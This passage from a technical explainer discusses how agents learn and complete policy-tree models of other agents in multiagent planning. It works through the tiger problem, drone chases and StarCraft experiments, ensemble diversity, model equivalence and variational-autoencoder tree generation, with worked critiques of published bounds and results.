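They ran the drone chase on 3×3 and 5×5 grids, with five actions and, in this version, five observations for each drone. The planning horizon was 3, 5 or 6 steps. For each grid, they logged varying numbers of simulated encounters, learned the fugitive's trees from the logs, solved the chaser's diagram and ran 100 simulations. In every simulation, the fugitive followed one of eight behaviours. The hand-built planner included all eight as candidates, with equal weight.

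The chaser earned more when it learned from more data. It also earned more with the compatibility test than with clustering or random actions, and its results varied less in most cases. Clustering was much better than random actions but erratic on the larger grid. At T=3 some rewards were negative because the chaser had little time to reach the fugitive. Longer horizons needed more data because the tree grows quickly. With five observations, it has 31 nodes at T=3 and 3,906 at T=6, where one pass fills at most six. The compatibility test was also faster than clustering, which needs an unpredictable number of rounds.

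From the StarCraft replays they extracted three observations and three actions, learned trees for T=5 and T=7, and had the resulting agent fight 80 contests. The compatibility test again outperformed clustering. Its rewards rose with the number of replays, while clustering's fluctuated without settling. The reported StarCraft results cover only these two methods. The paper plots all the rewards as curves without listing values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

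Oddly, the learned models beat the planner that held all eight behaviours. Pan and colleagues explain that learning lets the chaser concentrate on the true behaviour or the most probable ones, while equal weights make it hedge between all eight. Hedging can also hurt in the tiger problem. After two growls from the left, equal weights on the cautious and the hasty agent lead the subject agent to open a door. If the other agent is hasty, opening a door is 5.5 worse on average than listening.

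Still, the learned models can't have been better than the true ones. If the fugitive had picked one of the eight afresh each time with equal chances, and the data held no clue to its choice, then no chaser could do better on average than one that gave all eight equal weight and planned exactly. Either the logs favoured the behaviour the fugitive was going to use, or the learned models were lucky over 100 runs. A closer test would have let the hand-built planner use the same logs to set its eight weights. The experiment is good evidence for how to fill gaps, because the three learning methods all had the same data, but much weaker evidence against building models by hand.

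### Two guarantees, in numbers

Pan and colleagues also offer two mathematical bounds, one on the prediction and one on the reward. The prediction bound is

Pr(error ≤ η) ≥ 1 − |A| · e^(−2NT(η/|A|)²).

The error is the sum over actions of the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities. For example, the error is 0.3 if the estimate shifts 15 percentage points from one action to another. |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of recorded passes through the tree, so NT is the number of recorded steps. With three actions and an error of 0.3, the right-hand side becomes 1 − 3e^(−0.02NT). Below about 55 steps this is negative, so the bound is uninformative, since a probability is never negative.

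| Actions | Error | Steps before the bound means anything | Steps for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 55 | 205 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 495 | 1,843 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 224 | 640 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2,012 | 5,757 |

Even these figures are optimistic. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from the true mean. Each pass contains one action per step of the tree, so N passes give N observations of what the agent does at step three, but the formula counts NT. It also omits the factor of 2 in the usual two-sided form of the inequality. With both corrections, three actions and an error of 0.3 need 90 passes, or 270 steps at T=3, before the bound is informative.

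The bigger problem is how the proof defines error. It estimates the probability of an action at a given step as the share of all passes in which the agent took that action at that step, whatever it had heard before. *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces* (Chen, Doshi and Zeng, 2015), whose proof Pan and colleagues followed for their second bound, uses the same kind of share to judge how well a candidate tree fits the paths that another agent seems to have taken. Its example has six encounters in the tiger problem and a candidate that listens twice and then opens a door only after two growls from the same side. The differences in shares add up to 2/3.

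If the candidate's two doors are swapped, it opens the tiger's door after hearing the tiger twice. Half of its third-step nodes are still "listen", a quarter are still "open left" and a quarter "open right". Its score is therefore still 2/3, even though one of the inferred paths shows the agent opening the right door after two growls from the left. A completed tree can have a small error by this measure and still have the wrong action on many branches.

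The reward bound limits how much the subject agent's expected reward changes when it plans against the learned behaviour instead of the true one:

Δ ≤ ρ · R_max · ((T − 1)(1 + 3(T − 1)|Ω_i||Ω_j|) + 1).

R_max is the largest reward, and |Ω_i| and |Ω_j| are the numbers of possible observations for the subject agent and the modelled agent. The prediction error ρ is at most the earlier η plus the difference permitted by the compatibility test, and a stricter threshold ε reduces that difference. With the tiger problem's six and two observations, the large bracket at T=3 is 2 × (1 + 3 × 2 × 12) + 1 = 147, so the loss is at most 147ρR_max.

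With an error of 0.3 and a maximum reward of 10, the bound is 441. But the two expected rewards can't differ by more than 33, because a subject agent can always listen three times for a total of −3 and can never earn more than 30. To get the bound below 33, the prediction error has to be below about 0.022. Under the prediction bound as published, 95% confidence in an error that small takes about 36,600 recorded steps, or over 12,000 passes through a tree with four paths. Seeing all four paths takes about eight passes, so no actions are missing by the time the guarantee is informative.

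Worst-case bounds are often loose, and the drone results were clearly better than this bound suggests. The formula still shows how the worst case grows with T. In Pan and colleagues' drone experiment, the multiplier rises from 303 at T=3 to 1,881 at T=6.

### The same action in another context

The wrong "listen" in the cautious tree is an example of a general objection that Pan and colleagues raise in their 2024 paper. An agent's action at the fourth step depends on everything since the first step, not just the latest action and observation. A subject agent may be very sure what the modelled agent does after a certain growl at step two and still have little idea what it does after the same growl at step four.

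Whether to pool the steps depends on the modelled agent's memory. If the agent reacts only to its latest observation, pooling is right, because every step in the record is evidence about every depth of the tree and keeping the steps separate wastes data. If it adds up evidence over time, as any sensible agent does in the tiger problem, pooling mixes up situations that the agent treats differently. This does the most harm deep in the tree, where most of the gaps are.

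Any estimate for an empty node has to treat some different histories as if they were alike, because the record has no case with exactly that node's history. Frequency estimates use only the latest action and observation. The compatibility test is stricter, since it compares nodes at the same step and checks what comes after them.

None of the four methods uses the symmetry between left and right, which would solve the running example. Swapping left and right throughout the record turns the three passes in which the agent heard "left, left" and opened the right door into three in which it heard "right, right" and opened the left door, which fills the gap. Treating the two doors as alike is a safe assumption for a planner with the rewards of the tiger problem, but less safe for a person who has a favourite door.

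### Filling in several times

A second objection applies however good the estimate is. Once the subject agent has filled in a gap, the diagram treats the tree as if the agent had observed it in full, so the calculation leaves out the uncertainty about the missing action.

Statisticians have a remedy called multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in the 1987 book *Multiple Imputation for Nonresponse in Surveys*. Instead of filling a gap once, the analyst fills it m times, drawing each value from a probability distribution over the plausible ones. This gives m completed data sets. The analyst runs the same calculation on each and averages the answers. The variance of that average is

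W + (1 + 1/m)B,

where W is the usual sampling variance, averaged over the data sets, and B is the variance between the m answers. B is the part that a single fill-in leaves out.

Suppose the subject agent wants to know how often the cautious agent opens a door at its third step. Two growls come from the left in 37% of passes and from the right in another 37%. The cautious agent is on record as opening a door after "left, left", but its action after "right, right" is missing. The subject agent samples the missing action five times, getting a door three times and "listen" twice, so the five answers are 75%, 75%, 75%, 37% and 37%. The combined estimate is their average, 60%, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. All of that uncertainty comes from the missing action, because the growl probabilities are given in the problem and W is therefore zero. A single fill-in would have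 given either 37% or 75%, with no measure of the uncertainty.

Pooling the m completed trees requires no additional mechanism in an influence diagram. They all go into the model node, each with an equal share of the weight the incomplete tree would have had. The subject agent then plans once, taking all m versions of the other agent into account.

The earlier example, leaving the creaks aside, shows how filling in a missing action can affect a decision. The subject agent has heard two growls from the left and is at its last step. It knows that the modelled agent listened first, but has no record of the second action. In comparable records, six agents in ten opened a door at that point and four listened. If the subject agent fills in the most common action, it concludes that the tiger has moved, so it listens and gets −1. If it keeps ten versions of the record, six with a door opened and four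 with listening, its best choice is to open the right door, which earns about 0.07 on average. This gain is small, and false confidence is a more serious problem. If the subject agent makes a single random draw and gets "listen", it opens the right door expecting to earn 6.7, when the true average is 0.07.

The spread from multiple imputation is only as good as the distribution behind the draws. With the frequencies from the 18-step record, a thousand draws for the empty node would all be "listen", which is wrong, and the spread would be zero. One common repair is to add one imaginary case of each action to the counts. "Listen" then goes from three out of three to four out of six, and "open left" gets one chance in six. With many gaps, there are also more possible combinations than anyone could practically draw. Ten gaps in a drone's tree allow 5^10 combinations, nearly ten million.

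The completion methods in the drone experiment filled in each tree only once, so the experiment did not measure how much filling it in several times would have helped.

### Working from one's own observations

Everything so far assumes that the subject agent has the modelled agent's own log with a few entries missing. But during a chase, the subject agent has only a record of its own observations and actions.

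Chen and colleagues reconstruct the log. After each encounter, their subject agent enters its own actions and observations into the influence diagram and infers the other agent's most probable path, meaning its sequence of actions and observations. If the encounters go on long enough, the inferred paths together form the whole tree. This method imputes the data instead of the tree, but it has the same defect, because it keeps only the most probable path from each encounter and drops the others, however close in probability.

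*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) introduces LIAM, which trains two neural networks together instead of using trees. The encoder reads the subject agent's own observations and actions in order and, at each step, condenses them into a short list of numbers that serves as a hidden summary of the other agent. The decoder tries to reconstruct from this summary what the other agent observed and did at that step. Training minimises the squared error on the observation plus the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave to the actual action. The subject agent's policy learns at the same time, taking the summary and its current observation as inputs.

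LIAM needs the other agent's log only during training. Afterwards, it discards the decoder and runs the encoder on the subject agent's own observations. It has no empty nodes to fill, because the encoder produces a summary after any history, including one that never came up in training, though the summary may not be good in that case.

In one of their test games, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to tell each other by sending messages. In one episode the subject agent was red. At the start, the decoder gave red, green and blue values of about 0.3 each. By step 7 blue had the highest value and the agent was heading for the blue landmark. It kept sending messages and watching how its partner reacted, and after step 10 it turned to the red landmark. Over many episodes, the decoder got both the partner's action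 and the subject agent's own colour right more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

Papoudakis and colleagues also used a foraging game on a 20×20 grid, where some food takes two agents to lift, and a game in which three predators chase the subject agent. For each game they gave the other agents ten fixed policies and averaged the results over five training runs. They compared LIAM with an agent that could read the other agent's log during play, which gives a rough upper limit on performance, and with an agent that had memory but no model of others. In all three games, LIAM's results were closer to those of the agent that could read the log.

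A rival method, trained to identify which of the ten policies it was facing, nearly matched LIAM in the colour game, where different policies use visibly different messages. In the other two games it couldn't tell the policies apart and got lower returns. Reconstructing behaviour was more robust in those games, since two policies that have looked the same so far can share a summary without harm.

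Papoudakis and colleagues also tried representing uncertainty in LIAM by making its summary a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. This version did worse in the colour game. They suspect that the training penalty constraining the distribution was too strict, so the result counts more against this version than against representing uncertainty in general.

LIAM depends on the other agent's actions affecting what the subject agent sees. Otherwise the encoder gets no information about the other agent's policy and learns only an average over all the policies. Prediction was less accurate in the foraging and predator games, where the other agents were often out of sight. The main comparison used the same ten policies in training and evaluation, so it measures how well the summary identifies familiar behaviour. An agent with an unfamiliar policy could be much harder to model.

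Later work has extended the approach. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes POAM, which gives every agent it controls an encoder and decoder of this kind. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) does not need the other agents' log even in training. Its subject agent first plays with each known team on each known task, and stores only its own observations and actions, labelled with the team and the task. A recurrent network then learns to estimate the probability of each combination from such a record. In a new encounter, the subject agent mixes the policies it learned for the known combinations, weighted by these probabilities. In tests on grids with up to about a million states, the method identified teams and tasks well enough to help.

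This is close to the naming method that did poorly in two of Papoudakis and colleagues' games. The results may differ because the teams of Ribeiro and colleagues follow three clearly distinct strategies, such as heading straight for the nearest target or surrounding the most valuable one. Their method is also explicitly for known teams and tasks. It can always describe a team in terms of known behaviours, but that description will be wrong if the team is new.

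## Why several different models can predict better than one

Researchers give two reasons, which they often conflate, for a subject agent to keep several complete policy trees instead of planning against only the likeliest one. The coverage argument is that a varied candidate set is more likely to contain the true behaviour or something close to it. The averaging argument is that combining predictions from models with different errors partly cancels those errors. Coverage needs one nearly correct candidate, and the others can be very inaccurate as long as the subject agent identifies the good one. Averaging can work even when every candidate is wrong, but only if they are wrong in different directions.

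### When errors cancel

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, put the averaging argument into an equation. They wrote about committees of neural networks, but the equation holds for any models that predict a number. Suppose model i gives v_i as the probability that the modelled agent will listen, and the true probability is f. Each model has a nonnegative weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and the combined prediction is V = Σ w_i v_i. The model node of an influence diagram combines its candidate models in the same way.

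Each model's error splits into two parts, v_i − f = (v_i − V) + (V − f). Squaring this and taking the weighted average over the models gives

Σ w_i (v_i − f)² = Σ w_i (v_i − V)² + 2(V − f) Σ w_i (v_i − V) + (V − f)².

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a weighted average always cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

(V − f)² = Σ w_i (v_i − f)² − Σ w_i (v_i − V)².

The squared error of the models' average prediction equals their average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which measures how much they disagree. Since variance is never negative, the average prediction's squared error is never larger than the models' average squared error.

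If two equally weighted models predict 0.9 and 0.5 and the truth is 0.7, each has a squared error of 0.04, but their average is exactly right. Their disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from their average, is also 0.04. If they instead predict 0.9 and 0.1 and the truth is 0.9, their disagreement is four times as large, at 0.16. Their average is then 0.5, with a squared error of 0.16, which is half the models' mean squared error of 0.32. But the first model was exactly right, so the subject agent would have done better to use it alone.

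So the guarantee is about the average model, not the best one. With two equally weighted models, the averaged prediction beats the better model only if one model predicts too high and the other too low, and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

Predictions of a single action by a deterministic agent can't err on opposite sides of the true probability, because that probability is 0 or 1. Averaging can still help across several situations. Suppose one tree predicts the right action after a growl from the left and the wrong one after a growl from the right, and another tree does the reverse. Each tree has a total squared error of 1 over the two situations. Their average predicts 0.5 both times, for a total of 0.5. Averaging policy trees is therefore a way to hedge when the subject agent doesn't know which tree is right in which situation.

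Krogh and Vedelsby also worked out the best weights. A model should get a weight of zero if it is poor enough or too similar to the rest, as the model that predicted 0.1 should in the second example. The subject agent needs an estimate of each model's error to find these weights, but it can compute the models' disagreement without knowing the truth. This disagreement sets a lower limit on their average error. If half of thirty candidates are certain that a fugitive will turn north and half are certain that it won't, their average squared error is at least 0.25, whatever the fugitive does.

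Agreement does not provide the same information, because thirty candidates may all be wrong together. This is quite likely if they all come from the same short history. For example, every copy of the cautious agent's tree got the same wrong "listen".

Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement between networks to choose training data. Five networks learned a square wave, and at each step they received the true value at whichever of 800 random points they disagreed on most. They became more accurate than networks trained on randomly chosen points. A subject agent could do something similar by steering towards situations in which its candidate models predict different actions, if it has enough control over the encounter.

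Models can be made to differ by leaving out different training examples for each, but each model then has less data to learn from. In another test, each of the five networks trained without a different 40 of the 200 examples. Their average was just as accurate as when all five trained on all 200. In other set-ups, leaving out examples sometimes made the average more accurate and sometimes less.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain why. They consider what happens on average over many possible training sets, and prove that

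expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. Bias is the error that remains in a typical model of a given kind, variance is how much a model changes with its training data, and diversity is the expected disagreement between the models. More diversity reduces the error only if bias and variance stay the same, and most ways of making models more varied also change those. When Wood and colleagues trained ensembles to recognise handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks made a better ensemble because each was better on its own.

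The equation also depends on how one combines and scores the predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby's version needs squared error and an ordinary average. If the score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual action, the matching combination is a geometric mean, which multiplies the models' probabilities for each action, takes the nth root for n models and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible actions, predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 for one of them then combine to 0.75 instead of the ordinary average of 0.7. The geometric mean doesn't work for deterministic trees, because two trees that choose different actions each give the other's choice a probability of zero, so the product is zero for every action.

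Disagreement can even do harm if the subject agent predicts a single action by majority vote. Suppose two trees predict "listen" and a third predicts "open left". If the other agent listens, the vote is right, while a tree picked at random would be wrong a third of the time. If the other agent opens the left door, the vote is wrong, while a random tree would be right a third of the time. The trees disagree by the same amount in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong scoring, whether disagreement helps always depends on the true answer. With three independent models and only two possible actions, voting raises an accuracy of 60% to 65%, but lowers an accuracy of 40% to 35%.

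### When a varied set contains the truth

The coverage argument requires the candidate set to include the true behaviour, or a similar one that calls for much the same response. The subject agent must also shift its weight to that candidate in time to act on it. The argument does not depend on the models' errors cancelling.

Variety does not in itself make a set of candidates more likely to contain the true model. If all 2,187 three-step trees in the tiger problem were equally likely, any ten of them would have a 10/2,187 chance, or about 0.5%, of including the true one, however much they differed from each other. If some trees are more likely than others, the ten most likely give the best chance, and these may well resemble each other.

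A varied set of candidate models can be more likely to include one close to the true behaviour, even if it is less likely to include that behaviour exactly. Suppose 40% of agents are cautious, 30% listen twice and then open the door away from the latest growl, 20% are hasty (and listen at the third step), and 10% do something else. The subject agent has room for two candidates. The cautious and latest-growl trees have a 70% chance of containing the true behaviour, compared with 60% for the cautious and hasty trees. But the latest-growl tree differs from the cautious tree at only two of its seven nodes, so with the cautious and hasty trees, 90% of agents are within two nodes of a candidate. With the cautious and latest-growl trees, every hasty agent is at least four nodes away from both candidates.

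The second pair is also more useful here, because after two growls from the left the subject agent needs to know whether the other agent has already opened a door. Of the three, only a hasty agent has done so.

### Counting sequences and sub-trees

Someone who wants a varied set has to say what counts as variety. In their 2022 paper on diversifying behaviours, Pan and colleagues propose two measures. The path measure counts distinct behaviour sequences. For each length t from 1 to T, let D_t be the number of different sequences of t actions, with the observations between them, that occur in the set. Then

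path diversity = Σ D_t / k^(t−1),

where k is the number of possible observations. The division gives a short sequence more weight than a long one, on the grounds that early actions affect the interaction sooner. It also has a simple meaning. There are k^(t−1) possible runs of observations before the action at step t, so each term is the average number of different action sequences per run. A single tree scores 1 at every step, or T in total.

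The sub-tree measure adds F_t, the number of different trees one gets by cutting every candidate off after t steps:

sub-tree diversity = Σ (D_t + F_t) / k^(t−1).

In the published example, four three-step trees with two possible observations contain 2 different sequences of one step, 5 of two steps and 12 of three. Their path diversity is 2 + 5/2 + 12/4 = 7.5. Cutting the trees after one, two and three steps gives 2, 3 and 4 different trees. Sub-tree diversity includes these counts as well, so it is (2 + 2) + (5 + 3)/2 + (12 + 4)/4 = 12.

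The two measures applied to pairs of trees in the tiger problem show what they reward:

| Candidate set | Path diversity | Sub-tree diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and latest-growl | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Cautious and hasty | 5 | 7.5 |
| Cautious, and one that opens a door at the first step | 6 | 9.5 |

Both measures rank the hasty tree above the latest-growl tree as a companion to the cautious one, which fits the example above. But they rank even higher a tree that opens a door before hearing anything. An agent following that tree faces the tiger half the time and loses 45 on average. Neither measure accounts for how likely a behaviour is, so a tree with a different first action always scores well, even if that action is a poor choice.

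The extra term in the sub-tree measure captures new combinations of sequences already in the set. Suppose the set contains the cautious tree and one that always listens. We then add a tree that opens the right door after two growls from the left but never opens the left door, along with its mirror image. Every path in the two new trees already occurs in the old ones, so path diversity stays at 3.5, while sub-tree diversity rises from 5.5 to 6.

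The new trees describe a real possibility, an agent with a favourite door. But they make no difference to a subject agent that weights all its candidates equally and meets the other agent for only one pass through the tree. With two candidates or four, the subject agent forecasts a 50% chance that the other agent opens a door after two growls from the same side. The new trees matter only if the subject agent weights its candidates unequally or meets the same agent again.

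### New behaviours from known ones

Pan and colleagues start with a handful of known trees and generate more, roughly as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each known tree and a column for each full sequence that occurs in any of them. Enter 1 where the tree contains the sequence and 0 where it doesn't.
2. Keep only columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others.
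3. Take the modelled agent's own influence diagram, turn its decisions and rewards into ovals with probabilities, enter the sequences from step 2, and give the agent a random starting belief.
4. Draw an observation, choose the action with the highest reward, and continue in this way until a new tree is complete.
5. Add the tree to the set and recompute the diversity. Stop when it no longer changes or the set has reached its size limit.

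In the published example, three trees contain eight sequences, and step 2 keeps three of those sequences. It drops one that occurs in all three trees because its column equals the sum of two others. The remaining sequences are enough to tell the known behaviours apart, but they leave out what those behaviours have in common.

Step 4 excludes many of the less sensible trees by choosing rewarding actions, so the subject agent has to know the other agent's rewards and how well that agent can hear or see. Pan and colleagues motivate their work with competitors who hide their behaviour, and such competitors may hide their rewards too.

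The experiments compared three subject agents in the tiger problem and the drone chase, with planning horizons of 3 and 4. One had only the known trees in its model node. The other two also had generated trees, selected with the path measure for one and the sub-tree measure for the other. In each test, the modelled agent followed one particular tree, and the subject agent interacted with it for 50 rounds.

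The first tests started with six known trees. In the tiger problem, the selection added three more at T=3 and four at T=4, and the modelled agent then followed each of the resulting nine or ten trees in turn. The agent using the sub-tree measure earned the most in almost every case. The agent using the path measure did badly against a few behaviours. In the drone chase at T=4, it did badly against seven of thirteen, all of them fugitives that flew fairly straight to the safe house. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the path measure favouring a variety of routes and so missing the general direction. If so, selecting for variety left out the most ordinary behaviour, which was to head fairly directly for the safe house.

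These tests put the agent with only the known trees at a disadvantage, because some of the behaviours it faced came from trees that its rivals had added to their own candidate sets. The results show that having the true tree in the set helps a lot, but they don't show how often generated trees would match an agent from outside the experiment.

A second series, with four known and four added trees, tested the two situations separately. When the true behaviour was among the eight, both diversified agents again beat the plain one in most cases. When it was a newly generated tree outside all the candidate sets, the agent using the sub-tree measure did best in the tiger problem. In the drone chase, the two diversified agents did about equally well, and both beat the plain agent. All three agents did poorly against one behaviour at T=4 in the tiger problem because it was close to random.

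Two details weaken the comparison. First, the plain agent acted at random whenever it saw something that none of its candidates could explain, although a better fallback was available. In *Opponent Modeling in a PGM framework*, Søndberg-Jeppesen, Jensen and Zeng (2013) had suggested adding a candidate that behaves randomly, which takes over the weight if every other candidate turns out to be impossible. Second, some of the gaps between the agents were no bigger than the standard error, which is nearly 5 points for an average over 50 rounds if a player opens one door per round and finds the tiger one time in ten.

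Pan and colleagues also found that, across various numbers of known and added trees, the subject agent's average reward generally rose with the diversity of its candidate set. This held in both problems, apart from a small dip for the path measure in the drone chase. In the tiger problem the average reward was always negative, so more diversity generally meant smaller losses.

The plots cannot separate the effect of variety from that of set size. Adding a tree never lowers either measure, so a larger set will usually score higher. The sub-tree measure also tends to admit more trees, because it counts more of them as new. The plots do not compare sets of the same size, some chosen for diversity and others at random or for plausibility. Pan and colleagues conclude that neither measure suits every problem, and suggest taking the subject agent's own decisions into account.

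### Differences that change nothing

Two trees can differ at many nodes and still call for the same response. Researchers remove such duplicates with two tests of whether models are equivalent.

Behavioural equivalence is the stricter test. Two models of the other agent are behaviourally equivalent if solving them gives exactly the same policy, even if their beliefs or goals differ. Zeng and Doshi used this test to reduce thirty models of a fugitive to sixteen. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, apply it to a simulated school bully who has to predict how a teacher will punish him. The teacher chooses one of seven responses for each combination of whether the bully picks on his victim and whether another pupil laughs, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. The bully starts with 66 candidate teachers, who differ in how much they care about each pupil. Pynadath and Marsella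 tested 66 types of bully and found that each needed only four or five of the candidates. Across all 4,356 pairings, the teacher used just eight policies.

Finding behaviourally equivalent models means solving them and comparing their whole policy trees, which is slow for long horizons. In *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, Zeng et al. (2011) compare only the upper part of each tree and the beliefs the agent would hold where that part ends. This is faster but loses some quality.

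Value equivalence also merges models that behave differently, provided the difference does not matter to the subject agent. The three-step tiger problem shows how much this can save. If each agent's reward depends only on its own door, as in Zeng and Doshi's version, the other agent's third action comes too late to affect the subject agent. It can still move the tiger, but nobody acts after that. Only the top three nodes of the tree matter, so the 2,187 trees fall into 27 groups of 81. Thirty trees picked at random have about a 1.4% chance of including the true one, yet 27 well-chosen trees cover every possible behaviour as far as the subject agent is concerned. The cautious tree and the latest-growl tree are in the same group, so keeping both is a waste of space. (In Pan and colleagues' version the agents can share the gold, and the third action does matter.)

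*A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Conroy, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) defines two models as value equivalent if the subject agent's best policy has the same expected value with either one in the model node. A looser version allows a difference of up to ε. In the paper's drone example, a fugitive can take two quite different routes to a base, and the chaser intercepts it the same way on both.

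Taken literally, this definition merges models that should stay separate. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that knows its opponent always plays rock wins every round, and so does one that knows its opponent always plays paper. The expected values are equal, so the definition lets either model replace the other. But an agent that keeps only "always paper" will play scissors and lose every round to an opponent who always plays rock. Pynadath and Marsella use a safer test, which merges two models only if the agent would lose nothing, or less than a set limit, by planning with one when the other is true. This test would keep the two rock-paper-scissors opponents separate.

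Computing the expected values is also difficult in practice, because it requires solving the diagram one is trying to shrink. Conroy and colleagues avoid this by estimating the values from recorded play. In a drone chase with twenty models of the fugitive, merging only behaviourally equivalent models failed to solve a seven-step problem, while merging by value equivalence handled ten steps. In three-against-three StarCraft battles, value equivalence reduced the number of models by 20–30%. When ε was too large, the results became unpredictable because the subject agent had discarded behaviour it needed to predict.

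With enough recorded plays, the chaser earned more using the smaller set of drone models than using the full one. Conroy and colleagues attribute this to the full set's equal weights, which spread the forecast over all the behaviours. Merging alone can't explain the gain, though, because each model they keep inherits the weights of those it replaces. More probably, the weights were different, or the gain was partly due to chance, since there were only 200 simulated runs.

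### What extra candidates cost

Larger sets of models take longer to build as well as to solve. In Pan and colleagues' tiger problem at T=3, generating and selecting trees with the path measure took 0.35 seconds with three known trees and 328 seconds with seven. With the sub-tree measure, it took 443 seconds with seven known trees, and 574 seconds at T=4. These times don't include solving the diagram.

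Extra candidates can also make the forecast worse by taking weight away from the plausible ones. In the earlier tiger example with two growls from the left, equal weights on the cautious and hasty trees lead the subject agent to open the right door, because it gives less than a 68% chance to a door having been opened, and listening is better only above that level. Adding two trees for variety, one that listens and then always opens the left door and one that listens and then always opens the right, raises the path diversity from 5 to 7. But with equal weights on all four trees, the subject agent gives a 75% chance to a door having been opened, so it listens. If the other agent is cautious, this lowers the subject agent's score by 7.7 points on average.

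The same problem may have held back the planner with eight equally weighted fugitives. Merging equivalent trees doesn't solve it if the remaining tree gets all their weight. The subject agent can keep the two odd trees in case they are right, but give them 5% each instead of 25%. The weight on an opened door is then 55%, and the agent opens the right door again.

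## Generating complete candidates from incomplete histories

The 2022 method for generating varied trees starts from complete trees that the subject agent already knows, and it needs the modelled agent's rewards. A subject agent with only a short record has neither. For this case, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train a neural network on all the trees cut from the record, including those with gaps, and use it to generate as many new trees as they want. They then score the new trees and put the best ten in the model node. The network fills gaps using what it has learned from all the trees together, rather than repairing each tree separately.

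### The variational autoencoder

Like LIAM, an autoencoder has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from it. The code is too short to store every detail, so the networks must learn regularities to reconstruct the input well. For example, an agent that listens after a growl from the left will usually also listen after one from the right, so one number can represent both responses.

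An ordinary autoencoder copies well but is a poor source of new examples. Its codes can lie anywhere, with empty regions between them, and a code from an empty region may decode to nonsense. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in 2013, which avoids this by making the code random. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The computer draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and gives the decoder

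z = μ + σε.

The same tree therefore gets a slightly different code each time, and the decoder has to learn to rebuild the tree from each of these codes.

Training adjusts both networks to minimise a loss with two parts. The first is the reconstruction error, which measures how badly the output matches the input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the code is from a standard normal. For each number in the code it equals

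½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 if μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. If training minimised only the reconstruction error, it would push the codes far apart and shrink σ to almost nothing, which gives an ordinary autoencoder. If it minimised only the divergence, every tree would get the same distribution of codes and the decoder couldn't tell them apart. Minimising both gives similar trees overlapping codes, and a code between two trees tends to decode to a mixture of them.

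Suppose the code is a single number, with cautious trees centred on −1 and hasty trees on +1. A draw near 0 might decode to an agent that listens again after a growl from the left but opens a door after a growl from the right. That tree may not appear in the record, and generating it does not show that any agent behaves that way.

### A tree as 28 numbers

A network of this kind needs an input of fixed length. Pan and colleagues get one by adding an extra action, "empty", to the modelled agent's list. They write each node as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows the action. In the tiger problem, "empty" is 1000, "listen" could be 0100, "open left" 0010 and "open right" 0001. They then join the nodes row by row from the top of the tree, so a three-step tree becomes 7 × 4 = 28 numbers. The cautious agent's incomplete tree from the 18-step record is

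0100 0100 0100 0001 0100 0100 1000.

Each block's position in the list identifies the observations that lead to it. The last block always holds the action after two growls from the right, and here it is empty. A drone's three-step tree takes 21 × 6 = 126 numbers, and its four-step tree takes 510.

The decoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. If the true entry is x and the output is y, the error is −[x ln y + (1 − x) ln(1 − y)]. If the agent listens at some node, and the decoder outputs 0.7 for "listen" and 0.1 for each of the other three entries, the four errors add up to 0.67.

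Pan and colleagues multiply this error by a weight that depends on the row, because an early action affects everything that follows. The weight is ln(1 + h), where h is the number of steps left, including the current one. In a three-step tree the weights are ln 4, ln 3 and ln 2, or about 1.39, 1.10 and 0.69. An error in the first action therefore counts exactly twice as much as the same error in the third.

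This weighting differs only slightly from counting every node equally. The sixteen nodes in the bottom row of a drone's three-step tree get 66% of the total weight, compared with 76% under equal weighting, even though the drone passes through only one of them each time. The first action gets 8%. A weighting like the one in the path and sub-tree measures of diversity would give each row a third.

### What fills the gap?

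The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the record into pieces and assemble trees from them, with the split, union, roulette and graphing operators.
2. Turn each tree into a list of numbers and train the variational autoencoder on the lists.
3. Pick one of the training trees at random and pass it through the encoder, the random code and the decoder.
4. At each node, take the action with the largest output.
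5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough complete trees.
6. Score the new trees and keep the best K.

The new trees are therefore noisy copies of old ones. Pan and colleagues state that step 4 turns the outputs into a complete and valid tree, but the procedure in their appendix can leave nodes empty, because it picks the largest entry at each node and "empty" is one of the entries. The network has learned to copy its input, so where a training tree has a gap, the correct output is "empty".

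This problem is worse because all the trees come from one record, so many of them have the same gaps. In the 18-step record, all the trees lack an action after two growls from the right, so the network's training data always has "empty" there. The better the network learns this data, the more reliably it will reproduce the gap.

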